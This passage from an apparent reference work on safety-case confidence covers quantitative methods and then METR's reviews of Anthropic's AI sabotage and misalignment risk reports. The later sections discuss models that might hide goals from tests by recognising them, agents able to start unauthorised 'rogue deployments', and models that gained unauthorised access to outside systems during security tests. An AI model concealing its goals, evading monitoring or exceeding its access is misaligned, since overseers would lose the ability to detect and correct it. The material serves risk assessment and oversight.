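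There is little direct evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue mainly from practical experience and the philosophy of knowledge, and Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of one safety case. A good test would be to give matched teams the same safety case with planted flaws, tell only some of the teams to argue for the opposite conclusion, and count how many flaws each team finds.

Related research suggests that warning people about overconfidence does little. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. Even after a 20-minute lecture on probability that urged them to match their odds to their knowledge, they were correct on only 83% of the answers they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more. They should have been correct on at least 98%. Showing people a specific possibility seems to have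 a larger effect, since they gave causes far more weight when those causes had their own branches in the fault trees. That favours checklists of known defeaters, like the one Barrett and colleagues compiled for cyber misuse, although an incomplete checklist has the same weakness as a pruned tree.

The record of independent challenge is mixed. Turner and colleagues were outsiders when they exposed the missing antidepressant trials, but they had FDA files containing information that the journals lacked. QinetiQ was officially independent, but according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the review faulted both it and the ministry for failing to ask intelligent questions. Kelly lists a lack of people with the skills to challenge a safety case among the classic traps. Britain's Military Aviation Authority now devotes a chapter of its safety-case manual,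 *MASSC Issue 3*, to such pitfalls, which shows that it heard the criticism but not that later safety cases miss fewer hazards.

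## Methods for calculating overall confidence

After searching for missing hazards, a committee still has to combine its findings into one verdict, and people tend to do this badly by instinct. Researchers have therefore proposed formal methods in which an assessor gives a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula turns those numbers into confidence in the top-level claim. The result is only useful if the formula suits the structure of the argument and the numbers are reasonable.

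### Seven rules for the same three numbers

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby applied seven rules to one example. In the example, a claim rests on three subclaims, which an assessor holds with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| Rule | Structure that justifies it | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All three must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | 55% |
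| Product | All three must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | All three must be true, and each makes the next more likely (89%, then 95%) | 76.1% |
| Average | Each covers an equal, separate share of the cases | 85% |
| Weighted average | Each covers a separate share of the cases (50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| Largest value | Any one is enough, but the weaker two add nothing to the strongest | 90% |
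| Product of doubts | Any one is enough, and they fail independently | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt is 45% by the first rule and 0.3% by the last, a 150-fold difference. New evidence rarely changes the result that much. If assessors using the product rule collect enough evidence to halve all three doubts, their confidence rises from 61% to 79%. If they instead switch to the product of doubts without collecting any evidence, it rises to 99.7%. To reach that figure with the product rule, they would need about 99.9% confidence in each subclaim.

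The averages are the easiest rules to misuse. Suppose a hospital will send its new infusion pump to one of three wards but hasn't decided which. Because only one ward will get the pump, confidence that it will be safe there is the average of the confidence for each ward, weighted by the chance of choosing that ward.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use averages for arguments about hazards. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else. With 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the three respective subclaims, the weighted average is 90.5%, which is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system will cope with a single hazardous event. But over years of use, all three kinds of event may occur, and confidence that the system copes with all of them can't exceed 80%, the figure for the weakest subclaim.

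After combining the subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim. This can make the result too low. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the two doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves a doubt of 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessors are only 90% sure that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, the final figure is 89.5%, which is lower than the figure from testing alone. But even if the methods are not independent enough, the tests still support 95%, so the overall figure should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

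### Bayesian networks

None of the seven rules can represent how a wrong specification can damage several parts of an argument in different ways. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, the kind of model that Littlewood and Wright used for testing and verification. Once the assessor has drawn the arrows between the quantities and given a probability for every combination of values, a program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how a finding about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others.

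Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a program that passes its tests. Its network has five parts:

- The specification has a 99% chance of being correct.
- The system has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is, and 50% if not.
- The specification's testability is a judgment of how well tests based on it would reveal errors. It is high for 95% of correct specifications and 20% of wrong ones.
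- The test oracle is correct 99% of the time if the specification is correct and highly testable, and 70% if it is correct but less testable. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost always wrong too.
- The test result depends on the system and the oracle. A correct oracle passes every correct system and 5% of incorrect ones. A wrong oracle passes half of correct systems and about 86% of incorrect ones.

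Bloomfield and Rushby print 30% for that last figure, but their published results require about 86%. It is hard to assess an oracle directly, so they suggest examining the specification's testability before running the tests:

| | Testability not examined | Testability found to be high |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a correct system passes | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Chance that an incorrect system passes | 33.1% | 13.3% |
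| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Confidence in the system after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Confidence in the system after a failure | 59% | 36% |

Without the check, a third of incorrect systems pass. Only 1 specification in 100 is wrong, but wrong specifications cause about a third of the incorrect systems and nearly always make the oracle wrong too. An assessor who assumed the oracle's errors were independent of the system's would expect only about 8% of incorrect systems to pass.

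Most of the 99.49% in the first column was there before anyone ran a test, when confidence was already 98.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby made up these probabilities, and the results are sensitive to them. With the printed 30%, an incorrect system would pass 13.7% of the time without the check and 7.6% with it. A safety-case diagram also leaves out shared causes of error, so no program can derive the right network from it, and assessors have to work out the arrows themselves. If they overlook a shared cause, the network will still produce a precise result, but one calculated as if that cause did not exist.

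### Dempster-Shafer theory

A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing an assessor's judgment into belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and an undecided remainder. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an indicator light, with 0.2 assigned to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 left undecided. With ordinary probabilities, the assessor would have to divide the 0.3 between "on" and "off".

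For a pump battery that nobody has tested, the three numbers would be 0, 0 and 1. If two equally good tests contradicted each other, the numbers might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the first case the committee should order a test, and in the second it should find out why the tests disagree.

To combine two sources, assessors often use Dempster's rule. Let $s$ be a source's belief that the claim is true, $d$ its belief that it is false, and $u$ the undecided part. Then:

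$$\text{combined belief} = \frac{s_1 s_2 + s_1 u_2 + u_1 s_2}{1 - (s_1 d_2 + d_1 s_2)}$$

The numerator covers the cases where at least one source supports the claim and neither opposes it. The denominator excludes the cases where the sources contradict each other. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives an example that combines a fault tree analysis (belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1, uncertainty 0.2) with a set of tests (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The combined belief is 0.66 / 0.81, or about 0.815.

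The rule requires distinct sources of evidence. If a committee enters the same fault tree analysis twice, belief rises from 0.7 to 0.895 with no new evidence. Graydon and Holloway note that the researchers who proposed one of these methods acknowledged that safety evidence often isn't independent and left the problem for future work.

Removing contradictions can also produce strange results. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that the alarm caused an accident, another is 99% sure that the software did, and both give the battery the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule then gives the battery a probability of 100%, because it is the only cause that both investigators consider possible. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are still unsettled.

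### Putting bias into a meta-analysis

An ordinary meta-analysis doesn't widen its confidence interval to allow for possible bias in the studies. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) shows how to include suspected biases in the calculation. It reanalyses eight studies of anti-D, an injection given to rhesus-negative pregnant women to help protect their later babies from a blood disease. Only one study was a randomized trial, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years.

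The assessors first describe an ideal version of each study, without any flaws in its conduct. Internal bias comes from differences between the real study and this ideal version, such as patients dropping out. External bias comes from differences between the ideal version and the question that the assessors want to answer, such as a different dose. For each study, they estimate the likely size of the total bias, $b_i$, and the variance that expresses their uncertainty about it, $v_i$. Then:

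$$\text{adjusted result} = Y_i - b_i \qquad \text{adjusted variance} = SE_i^2 + v_i$$

Turner and colleagues also allow for unexplained differences between studies, which the next example leaves out.

In the two-hospital example from the first section, Hospital A found 4 fewer dosing errors per 1,000 infusions and Hospital B found 2 fewer, which gave a pooled estimate of 2.4 with a standard error of 0.9. Suppose assessors then learn that B's nurses probably under-reported errors on the new pump. They judge that this exaggerated the benefit by about 1, with a variance of 3. B's result falls to 1 and its variance rises from 1 to 4, the same as A's. The pooled estimate barely changes, to 2.5, but its standard error rises to 1.4, so the 95% interval now includes zero.

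In the anti-D analysis, the adjustment made the treatment look about 10% more effective and almost tripled the variance, so the interval became about 1.7 times as wide. Less rigorous or less relevant studies kept some influence, whereas the original appraisal for the British health service had based its main conclusions on just two studies.

A bias that affects every study needs a single term in the model, because averaging the studies doesn't reduce it, just as averaging didn't remove the error from the flow meter that ten hospitals shared. Suppose the bias in each of ten equally weighted studies has a variance of 4. Modeling it as ten independent biases adds only 0.4 to the variance of the average, but a shared bias adds 4. The anti-D studies that used women from earlier years as controls could have had this problem, since any other improvement in care over time would make the treatment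 look better in all of them.

The bias estimates usually come from expert opinion. In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, four people assessed the internal biases and another four assessed the external ones. After a group discussion, each assessor independently marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as not. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, set out to combine such opinions with data on bias from a large collection of past meta-analyses, so that the estimates would depend less on the choice of assessors.

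### Counterexamples to nine methods

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each method's published example. Then they looked for a variant of it that gave an implausible result, keeping the original rules and weights where possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. They found such variants for nine of the twelve. Of the remaining three papers, two had no example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

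One of their counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards, and a method that averages belief over them:

1. Formal proofs show that engineers have eliminated the first 20 hazards. Belief in each of these claims is 0.8.
2. The fault tree analysis and tests described above support the claim about the last hazard, with a combined belief of 0.815.
3. Belief that the engineers have dealt with every hazard is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.
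4. It then turns out that someone entered the wrong premises for the proof about hazard 20. Belief in that claim falls to 0.05.
5. The new average is (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

Under the method's original criterion, an argument fails when the undecided part is very large compared with belief. Here the undecided part is only 0.096, so the argument still passes, although nobody has valid evidence that hazard 20 is gone.

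The result also depends on how the analysts count hazards. If they describe the first 19 as one broad hazard, with the same evidence, the average drops from 0.765 to (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555. Graydon and Holloway give 0.079, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3, and conclude that the argument would fail. With the correct figure it would probably still pass, but a change of wording shouldn't change the result.

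Another method made the opposite error by multiplying the confidence levels for individual hazards. In one case, 4 hazards were certainly under control, and confidence was very high for another 13 and high for the remaining 3. The method gave very low confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same rating when 19 hazards were certainly under control and there was almost no evidence about the twentieth, so it couldn't distinguish many small doubts from a serious gap in the evidence.

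Researchers had tested only two of the twelve methods on people. In one experiment, 31 students judged simple arguments, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about one step on the rating scale, which was about as much as the students' repeated judgments differed. But the researchers had used the same data to adjust the method, and agreement between the method and the students doesn't show that the answers were correct. For the other method, 21 safety experts saw a presentation, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on whether it did.

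Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify relying on these methods to decide whether to use a critical system unless strong, direct evidence showed that the results were trustworthy. They didn't claim that the underlying mathematics was wrong. They proposed checking whether different people get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The first check is too weak alone because a method that always gives "medium" would pass it.

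### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most of their own rules could also hide one weak subclaim among many. They therefore say that nobody should calculate confidence until the argument has passed a separate check of its logic. In that check, assessors look for defeaters and resolve them, then judge whether every subclaim is true and whether the subclaims together establish the parent claim. The failed proof for hazard 20 would stop the assessment before anyone calculated an average.

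This answers the extreme counterexamples well, but it doesn't help much when the doubt is spread evenly. Suppose a system has 20 equally important hazards, and assessors are 90% confident that each is under control. They might reasonably judge all 20 claims true, and the average confidence is 90%. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 12%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as extra checks, because both are sensitive to weak subclaims and long lists. Here the extra check would be far more informative than the main result.

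Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how hazards are counted. In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, two subclaims with confidence levels of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each give less confidence than one large one. That is true of tests, but a claim about part of a hazard is usually easier to support than a claim about all of it, so confidence in each part should go up. A better remedy is to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten parts. Together they then carry half the total weight, and the average stays at 72.5%.

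Graydon and Holloway used a Bayesian network to test the effect of doubts about whether the list of hazards was complete. When they cut confidence in its completeness from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby's method handles this case better. It treats completeness as a side-claim and multiplies by it, so confidence would fall from 76.5% to 0.09%. That is too low as a probability of safety, because a system with an unlisted hazard may never hurt anyone, but no assessor would overlook such a drop.

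The inputs are subjective whichever rule the assessors choose. If one assessor gives ten independent claims 95% each and another gives them 90%, the product rule turns that small difference into overall confidences of about 60% and 35%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculations for comparing arguments, finding weak points and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. A fair amount of error is acceptable for those purposes. Using a calculated 95% to approve a system is much harder to defend without the kind of test that Graydon and Holloway asked for, which Bloomfield and Rushby don't provide.

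### What practitioners use

Few practitioners seem to use these calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems:

| Method | People who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Searching for defeaters | 12 |
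| Checklists | 9 |
| Quantitative method on a real system | 2 |

Only one person had a clearly positive opinion of quantitative methods. Thirteen had a negative opinion, and they doubted that the results were trustworthy, that people could choose sensible inputs, and that a regulator would accept the answer. The methods also take considerable work. One recent method needs four numbers for every item at the bottom of the argument and three for every claim above, so a case with 500 items and claims in total would need between 1,500 and 2,000.

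Diemert and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Sixteen of the interviewees thought that assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended. One said that their organisation's first search for defeaters found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed, around 12 of which were not easy to fix. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a systematic search for objections can find faults that a calculation would miss.

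*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't use probabilities. Assessors mark a claim true or false only if they have strong knowledge of it. Strong knowledge requires evidence that points clearly one way after a search for counterevidence, an uncontroversial interpretation of that evidence, and a trustworthy source and methods. Without strong knowledge, assessors mark the claim uncertain, unless they can safely treat it as an assumption that someone will control. If they can't justify a step in the argument, that step's conclusion is uncertain too.

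One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. In a test, it found cracks about as well as experts who looked at the same photographs. But the top-level claim compares it with experts who inspect the structure in person, and they might see cracks that the photographs don't show. Nobody had ruled this out, so the top-level claim was uncertain, however good the test result was.

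Under this method, assessors withhold approval if any claim the argument needs is uncertain, so strong findings can't hide a serious gap. But once assessors mark a claim true, they no longer count any small doubt about it. They could mark 20 independent claims true at 98% confidence each and accept the conclusion, despite a 33% chance that at least one is false. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tried the method on real cases.

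## Risk reports on frontier AI models

The AI company Anthropic publishes risk reports that end in verdicts such as "very low" rather than calculated probabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them. It usually judges the verdict and the argument for it separately, so its reviews show which of the errors described so far occur in practice.

### The first report

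*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might, on their own initiative and against the company's wishes, help cause a catastrophe. It called the risk very low but not fully negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the argument. The report lists nine pathways to harm, including deliberately poor safety research, tampering with the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions in governments. It also makes three claims about the model Claude Opus 4 that bear on all nine:

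1. It is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

A serious risk on any one of the nine pathways would defeat the verdict. Within a single pathway, the claims work more like alternatives, so one may be enough even if another is wrong. A model without dangerous goals has no reason to attempt sabotage, and a model that bungles long tasks would probably fail at it. But the case for every pathway relies on the same three claims, so a mistake about one claim would weaken the case on all of them.

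METR agreed with the verdict and with the low rating for each pathway, but only "mostly agreed" with the second and third claims. The evidence for the second claim came from complex tasks, where a model has to write out its reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could have simple thoughts about harmful goals without writing them down. This is a scope mismatch, because evidence from complex tasks can't rule out simple, unwritten thoughts.

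Anthropic had also cited how easily users could trick the model into ignoring its rules as a sign of limited ability. METR considered this barely any evidence, because a very able model might be just as easy to trick (a likelihood ratio near 1). A third objection was that the report didn't say which evidence was critical. That is a fault of presentation rather than one of the errors this reference covers, but it makes those errors harder to find.

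Anthropic addressed many objections by revising its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

### The argument about Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar case for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with eight pathways and four general claims. The next table lists the claims with the ratings and main objections from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The names of the errors are this reference's, not METR's.

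| Claim | METR's agreement | Main objection | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | The argument is mainly about one stage of training, and such goals could arise in others | Missing route to harm |
| 2. Tests, monitoring and inspection of the model's inner workings found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Only minor issues | None |
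| 3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those checks | Uncertain | The model may recognise tests | Shared cause of error |
| 4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agree | Little evidence sets an upper limit on its abilities | Weak evidence |

The second claim is a null result, and METR agreed that it correctly describes what Anthropic found. Its strength as evidence depends on the third claim, the only one of the four that METR marked "Uncertain".

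How much a clean result lowers the chance that a model has dangerous goals depends on how often a dangerous model could hide them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 5% before any checks and that a harmless model always passes. If a dangerous model could hide its goals only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.26%. If it could hide them half the time, the same result lowers the chance only to 2.6%.

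The fourth claim offers a further safeguard, but it may fail together with the third. Suppose a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of getting past Anthropic's security and monitoring. Multiplying 0.26% by 10% gives about 1 in 3,800. But a model that can fool its assessors is probably more capable than they think in other ways too. If it could hide its goals half the time and then had a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, the result would be roughly 1 in 80, about fifty times higher.

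METR raised several smaller objections:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large for strong assurance from the older model's behaviour. This is a scope mismatch between versions.
- An automated check of the training tasks failed to run on 4% of them. That is missing evidence, and Anthropic largely repaired it by having people look at the unchecked tasks.
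- Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do harm. The correction was reassuring about that result, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the other experiments. This is doubt about the argument itself.
- The report never said how much bad behaviour would have counted against the verdict. This resembles a non-inferiority trial with no margin chosen in advance.

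METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

### Weeks without a major incident

That record is better evidence about ability than about intentions. With so many people trying out a new model, someone would probably have noticed a startling new skill. But a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do harm would also go several weeks without incident.

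A few weeks of observation also cannot put a tight limit on how often rare events happen. By the rule of three, six weeks without an incident rule out only rates above one every two weeks, at 95% confidence.

"No incidents" also means only that no one has found any. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

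Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed another set, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It occurred in testing, so METR's statement about public use in March was still accurate. But it happened before Anthropic's February report on the model, and nobody writing or reviewing that report could have known about it.

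Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This search is much stronger evidence than the first scan because it covered far more material and found all four known incidents again. But it isn't fully independent of the models under suspicion, since Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search's first stage had flagged.

### A survey of sixteen people

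Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered automated research. The worry is that a model that can do scientists' work could speed up progress in AI, or in fields such as biology, beyond what anyone could manage. Anthropic described the risk of Opus 4.6 causing such a catastrophe as very low.

The argument had three steps. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. The automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields, so those fields were safe from automation for now too. The risk was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had already mastered most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer show that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic based the first step mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

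METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its verdict. The crucial question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

| Problem | Why it matters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50% | A person who thought 40% and a person who thought 0.1% had to give the same answer | Weak evidence |
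| Five people first gave some other answer, and Anthropic followed up with them | Follow-up could correct mistakes in one direction only | Selective evidence |
| The survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" | The wording could push all 16 answers the same way | Shared cause of error |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Opinions about a model are a stand-in for its ability | Scope mismatch (surrogate outcome) |
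| Only 16 people took part | A few different answers could change the result | Imprecision |

The first problem is the most damaging. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey results would have been the same as if they had all thought the chance was negligible. Surveying 1,600 people with the same options would not have fixed this. METR suggested adding an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting people write down any percentage.

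Following up with only five people was a milder version of retesting a system only when it fails. Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. But nobody went back to the other eleven, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question.

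In its original review, METR (2026) also reported a counting error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted missing evidence as favourable. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated version of the review.

METR would have objected to the argument even if the survey had been perfect. A model that carries out all the experiments while people choose the direction has not fully automated research, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously. The report left out this route to harm. The second step of the argument also depended on the claim that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, and the report gave no explicit argument for this.

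### A true verdict and an inadequate report

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict without this outside evidence.

Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that the risk is very low. The survey is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and raises this to 93%. The outside evidence, with a ratio of 10, then raises it to 99%. An assessor who reads only the report and comes away 99% confident is overconfident, even though that figure is right for someone who has seen all the evidence.

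The difference matters most for the next model. Evidence from months of public use can't help a company decide whether to release a model, because it comes after the release. If the company uses a model only internally, that evidence never becomes available. If people remember that METR agreed with the last verdict but forget why, they will trust the next report of the same kind too much.

METR's rating scale reserves the label "critical" for problems that lead it to disagree significantly with a report's main conclusion. A gap in the argument therefore counts as merely "significant" if METR has other reasons to accept the conclusion. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the problems critical if the answers had not been good enough. If METR rated the conclusion and the report's support for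 it separately, its agreement with the conclusion would not lower the rating of a gap in the argument.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report covered the period to 15 July 2026. It raised the risk rating for misaligned models, those that act on aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because the best tests could no longer measure further improvement, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

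The argument about misalignment had grown more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides it into eight claims. One of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the kind of side-claim that the hospital committee forgot to write down. Another is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

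- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Each of the four is worded more weakly than the claim they support. That can be legitimate if they don't share a weakness. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that an assessor starting at 50% would reach each figure from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are conditionally independent, together they bring the chance down to about 1.8%. If all four rest on much the same information, it stays near 20%. Two of them could easily share a weakness, because test recognition would undermine both the model's own assessment and the lessons drawn from earlier models that also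 recognised tests. Anthropic lists test recognition among the limitations of its argument.

The report also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had been off for part of the company's traffic for eleven months. Earlier tests of the filters could have been accurate, but they didn't apply to chats where the filters weren't running. If filters stop 99% of dangerous requests where they run, but don't run on 5% of traffic, about 6% of dangerous requests get through rather than 1%.

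Such disclosures also affect how much to trust the rest of a report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring, presuming the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

METR's first review of this report appeared in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summed it up as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Reviewers who work this way can find faults in the reasoning but can't independently check the data. Treating their agreement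 as a second line of evidence would count the same data twice, as would treating the agreement of a consultant who only reads the pump engineers' report that way.

### Less than two, or about two?

METR had far more access for its November reviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

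In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

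The central estimate was below 2 in both versions, but the public version omitted the uncertainty around it. This is close to the mistake of reading "no significant harm" as "no harm", since the data did not establish whether the factor was above or below 2.

METR's own estimate also needs its qualifications. METR thought that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. A composite of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As with the pump tests, the interval leaves out doubt about the assumptions. It covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

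Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, summarising the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly".

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and was as cautious about staff opinion as it had been in the spring. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run, so personal speed is a poor measure of the company's rate of progress.

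### Four companies and one evaluator

In May 2026, METR published a broader assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It organised the evidence by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could do it without the companies stopping them). Harm requires all three, so a company can argue for safety by showing that one is absent.

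URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises METR's main finding that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission. METR could not rule out any of the three for this limited kind of harm.

This is compatible with METR's agreement, in the same spring, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because the two verdicts have different scopes. The Frontier Risk Report's verdict is about whether agents could start a small unauthorised operation, while the Opus 4.6 verdict is about whether a model's actions would substantially enable a catastrophe. A small operation might never lead to one. The Frontier Risk Report also has limits, since it concentrates on agents that intentionally cause harm within a company and leaves out less direct ways of undermining human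 control.

According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

For OpenAI, the closest counterpart to Anthropic's reports also comes from METR. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and assessed its risks before release. Anthropic writes the argument in its own reports and METR looks for faults in it, whereas METR itself assessed the OpenAI model. That removes the developer's temptation to argue for its own product, but it leaves METR's reasoning without an outside reviewer. METR also made the assessment before the public had used the model, so it couldn't draw on the kind of uneventful weeks of public use that supported the verdict on Opus 4.6.

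Much of the public's outside evidence about these companies therefore depends on one organisation, METR. A blind spot at METR could affect its reviews of Anthropic, its assessments of OpenAI and its report on all four companies. Several evaluators with different methods would reduce that risk more than further reviews by METR would.

### Evidence that readers can't see

In October 2025, METR found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. A year later, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

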